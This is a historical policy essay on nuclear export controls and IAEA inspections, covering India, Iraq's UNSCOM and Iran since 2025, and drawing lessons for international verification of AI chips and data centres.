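India exploded a nuclear device on 18 May 1974 and called it peaceful. Canada considered the test a breach of the agreement under which it had supplied the CIRUS reactor. India replied that it had broken no agreement. The reactor had never been under IAEA safeguards.

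Later that year the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to bring the exporting countries together. About fifteen governments began meeting in London in 1975, privately at France's request, and became known as the Nuclear Suppliers' Group. Their 1977 guidelines called for safeguards on plants built with transferred technology, and for restraint in selling equipment for reprocessing or for enrichment, which concentrates the uranium needed for reactors or bombs. The restraint applied even to buyers that had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Many of these buyers complained, because the treaty had promised members the "fullest possible exchange" of peaceful nuclear technology.

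Critics called the group a cartel. The charge is more convincing as a complaint about who made the rules than as a claim of price-fixing. The sellers agreed on conditions in private, without the buyers, but they kept competing for orders. West Germany, for example, refused an American request to cancel its sale to Brazil of eight reactors, along with enrichment and reprocessing technology.

The IAEA had little power to protect buyers. Formally, the agency had supplied Yugoslavia with its American-built reactor at Krško. When a 1978 US law required new terms, a Yugoslav delegation went to Vienna to ask the agency for help. Its director general, Sigvard Eklund, raised the matter with the American vice-president, without success. A neutral body that issued operating licences for AI chips would be in the same position if an American company still held the signing key.

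After the 1991 Gulf War the suppliers tightened their rules again. They required any country outside the five recognised nuclear powers to put all its nuclear activities under safeguards before buying from them. India refused because it had a weapons programme. In September 2008 the group exempted India after a US-led campaign.

In return, India opened its civilian plants to inspection, but not its military ones. The preamble to its agreement with the IAEA, reprinted in *Full Text of the India-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* (2008), refers to India's "sovereign and inalienable right" to nuclear research. India had not joined the treaty or given up its bombs. Washington wanted a closer strategic partnership and American companies wanted to sell reactors, and these interests did more than any inspection result to end 34 years of restrictions.

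### Inspectors and American intelligence in Iraq

Iraq accepted safeguards on all its declared nuclear material in 1972. In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Tamuz 1, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad that was under IAEA safeguards. France had delivered 12.3 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, about half of what a beginner would need for a bomb. Israel argued that Iraq would secretly make plutonium in the reactor between inspections, which took place only twice a year.

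Fischer thinks the French engineers on site and the more frequent inspections already planned would have exposed such a scheme, but accepts that Iraq wanted a bomb. Iraq later carried out important parts of its weapons programme at the same research centre, hidden from the inspectors by a high earth bank. The inspectors were checking the material Iraq had declared, so their findings about it could be correct even while Iraq built a weapon nearby.

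After the Gulf War the UN Security Council gave inspectors much greater powers. They could go anywhere in Iraq without notice, copy documents and take samples. The IAEA handled the nuclear work, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), looked for chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles. UNSCOM had few experts and little equipment of its own, so it borrowed both from governments, above all the United States.

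UNSCOM also accepted help from intelligence agencies to listen to Iraqi communications and find out how Iraq was hiding weapons. In January 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had used this arrangement for its own purposes. American officials denied working with UNSCOM to undermine the Iraqi government. In March the *Washington Post* reported that American intelligence had also hidden eavesdropping equipment in UNSCOM's remote monitoring system for three years. The equipment intercepted ordinary Iraqi military messages, most of which had nothing to do with banned weapons, and the Americans had not told UNSCOM about it.

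If that report is right, a verification system contained the kind of hidden function that Chinese regulators say they fear in American chips. UNSCOM's neutrality did not protect Iraq, because UNSCOM's own managers did not know about the function. Crypto AG's customers had also relied on a reputation for neutrality, but in that case the company's owners were responsible for the deception. A better precaution would have been to let Iraqi engineers choose some of the monitoring units and take them apart, as American engineers had proposed for seismic stations.

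UNSCOM's inspectors had already left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, so the press reports did not cause the breakdown. Iraq had long accused the inspectors of spying, though, and had also obstructed them and concealed weapons programmes. In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a commission whose staff worked for the UN instead of being on loan from governments, but Iraq did not let inspectors return until November 2002. The IAEA had made a similar choice about staffing in 1961, when its board decided that all safeguards inspectors must be full-time agency officials.

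### Iran and the IAEA since 2025

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States later joined the attack, bombing nuclear sites. Iranian officials accused Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, of bias and of giving the attackers a pretext. Iranian media claimed that the agency had passed information about nuclear scientists to Israel, but nobody outside Iran appears to have confirmed this.

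Iran suspended cooperation in July. In September it agreed with the agency on a way to resume inspections, but it abandoned that agreement in the autumn after European governments triggered the return of UN sanctions. Another war began on 28 February 2026, and Iran's nuclear sites came under attack again.

By November 2026 inspectors had still not returned to the sites bombed in June 2025. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, reports that in the previous quarter they had visited only the undamaged power station at Bushehr. Iran had not said what had happened to its highly enriched uranium, some of it close to weapons grade. The IAEA was also "increasingly concerned" about an enrichment plant at Isfahan, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran had declared the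 plant a day before the 2025 war, and the agency had yet to confirm its exact location, as i24NEWS reported in *IAEA raises alarm over lack of access to Iran’s Isfahan enrichment plant* (2026).

Grossi told the Security Council in October that Iran was legally obliged to grant access (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026). Iran's ambassador to the agency, Reza Najafi, replied the following month that holding Iran responsible for the interruption reversed cause and effect and blamed the victim instead of the aggressor (Press TV, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026). Iran also pointed to an American offer of rewards for nuclear information (EconoTimes, *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access*, 2026).

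The accusation that the agency supplied a pretext does little to show bias, because inspectors have to report what they find, and the board has to judge it, even when another country is looking for a reason to attack. But Iran's fear of giving away locations is reasonable. Iran could be secretive about Isfahan to hide a weapons effort, to protect a plant from bombers, or both, and nobody can tell which without an inspection. A register of AI chips would create a similar risk, because a list of every large data centre would also be useful to a military planner.

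The agency's funding also leaves it open to suspicion. Hibbs noted in 2013 that it relied increasingly on a few advanced countries, led by the United States, for voluntary contributions to safeguards, and that some of its governors thought this threatened its impartiality.

### Why states accepted inspection

| State | Early position | What had changed | What it accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| American customers | Preferred American inspectors to the IAEA's | Washington made IAEA inspection a condition of supply | IAEA inspection of American-supplied plants |
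| Soviet Union | Opposed safeguards until 1963 | It wanted inspectors in West Germany | Inspection of others from 1963, and of some of its own plants from 1985 |
| West Germany and Japan | Feared commercial disadvantage | They won special terms, and the nuclear powers offered to open civilian plants | Inspection of all civilian nuclear material |
| India | Opposed most safeguards | It wanted foreign reactors and fuel | Inspection of imported plants, and of its declared civilian plants after 2008 |

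Openness explains little of this. The rules were public, and India and the Soviet Union had helped to write the statute, yet both opposed safeguards for years and then dropped their opposition without learning anything new about them. Openness did make the details easier to settle. Forty-eight countries took part in drafting the standard safeguards agreement for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took about nine months.

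Having an international body run the inspections mattered mainly to America's rival, the Soviet Union. America's customers would have been happy to keep American inspectors, but the Soviets would hardly have trusted Americans or EURATOM to inspect West Germany. Without the IAEA, the two superpowers would have had no inspectorate they could both support.

The best explanation for why buyers let inspectors in is that they wanted the technology. This incentive worked only while sellers insisted on inspection. France helped Israel build the Dimona reactor and a reprocessing plant, and South Africa sold France uranium without safeguards in 1963 after Canada refused to sell it on those terms. American chips would likewise lose their value as a bargaining tool if buyers could get good Chinese chips with no location check.

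Pressure from both superpowers best explains why inspection spread from individual sales to whole countries. That pressure never brought India, Israel or Pakistan into the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and West Germany and Japan joined only after hard bargaining.

The United States and China could follow this history most closely by jointly requiring inspections of AI data centres in other countries. China has some experience of that role, having joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004. But this would leave out American and Chinese data centres, which an agreement between the two countries would most need to cover.
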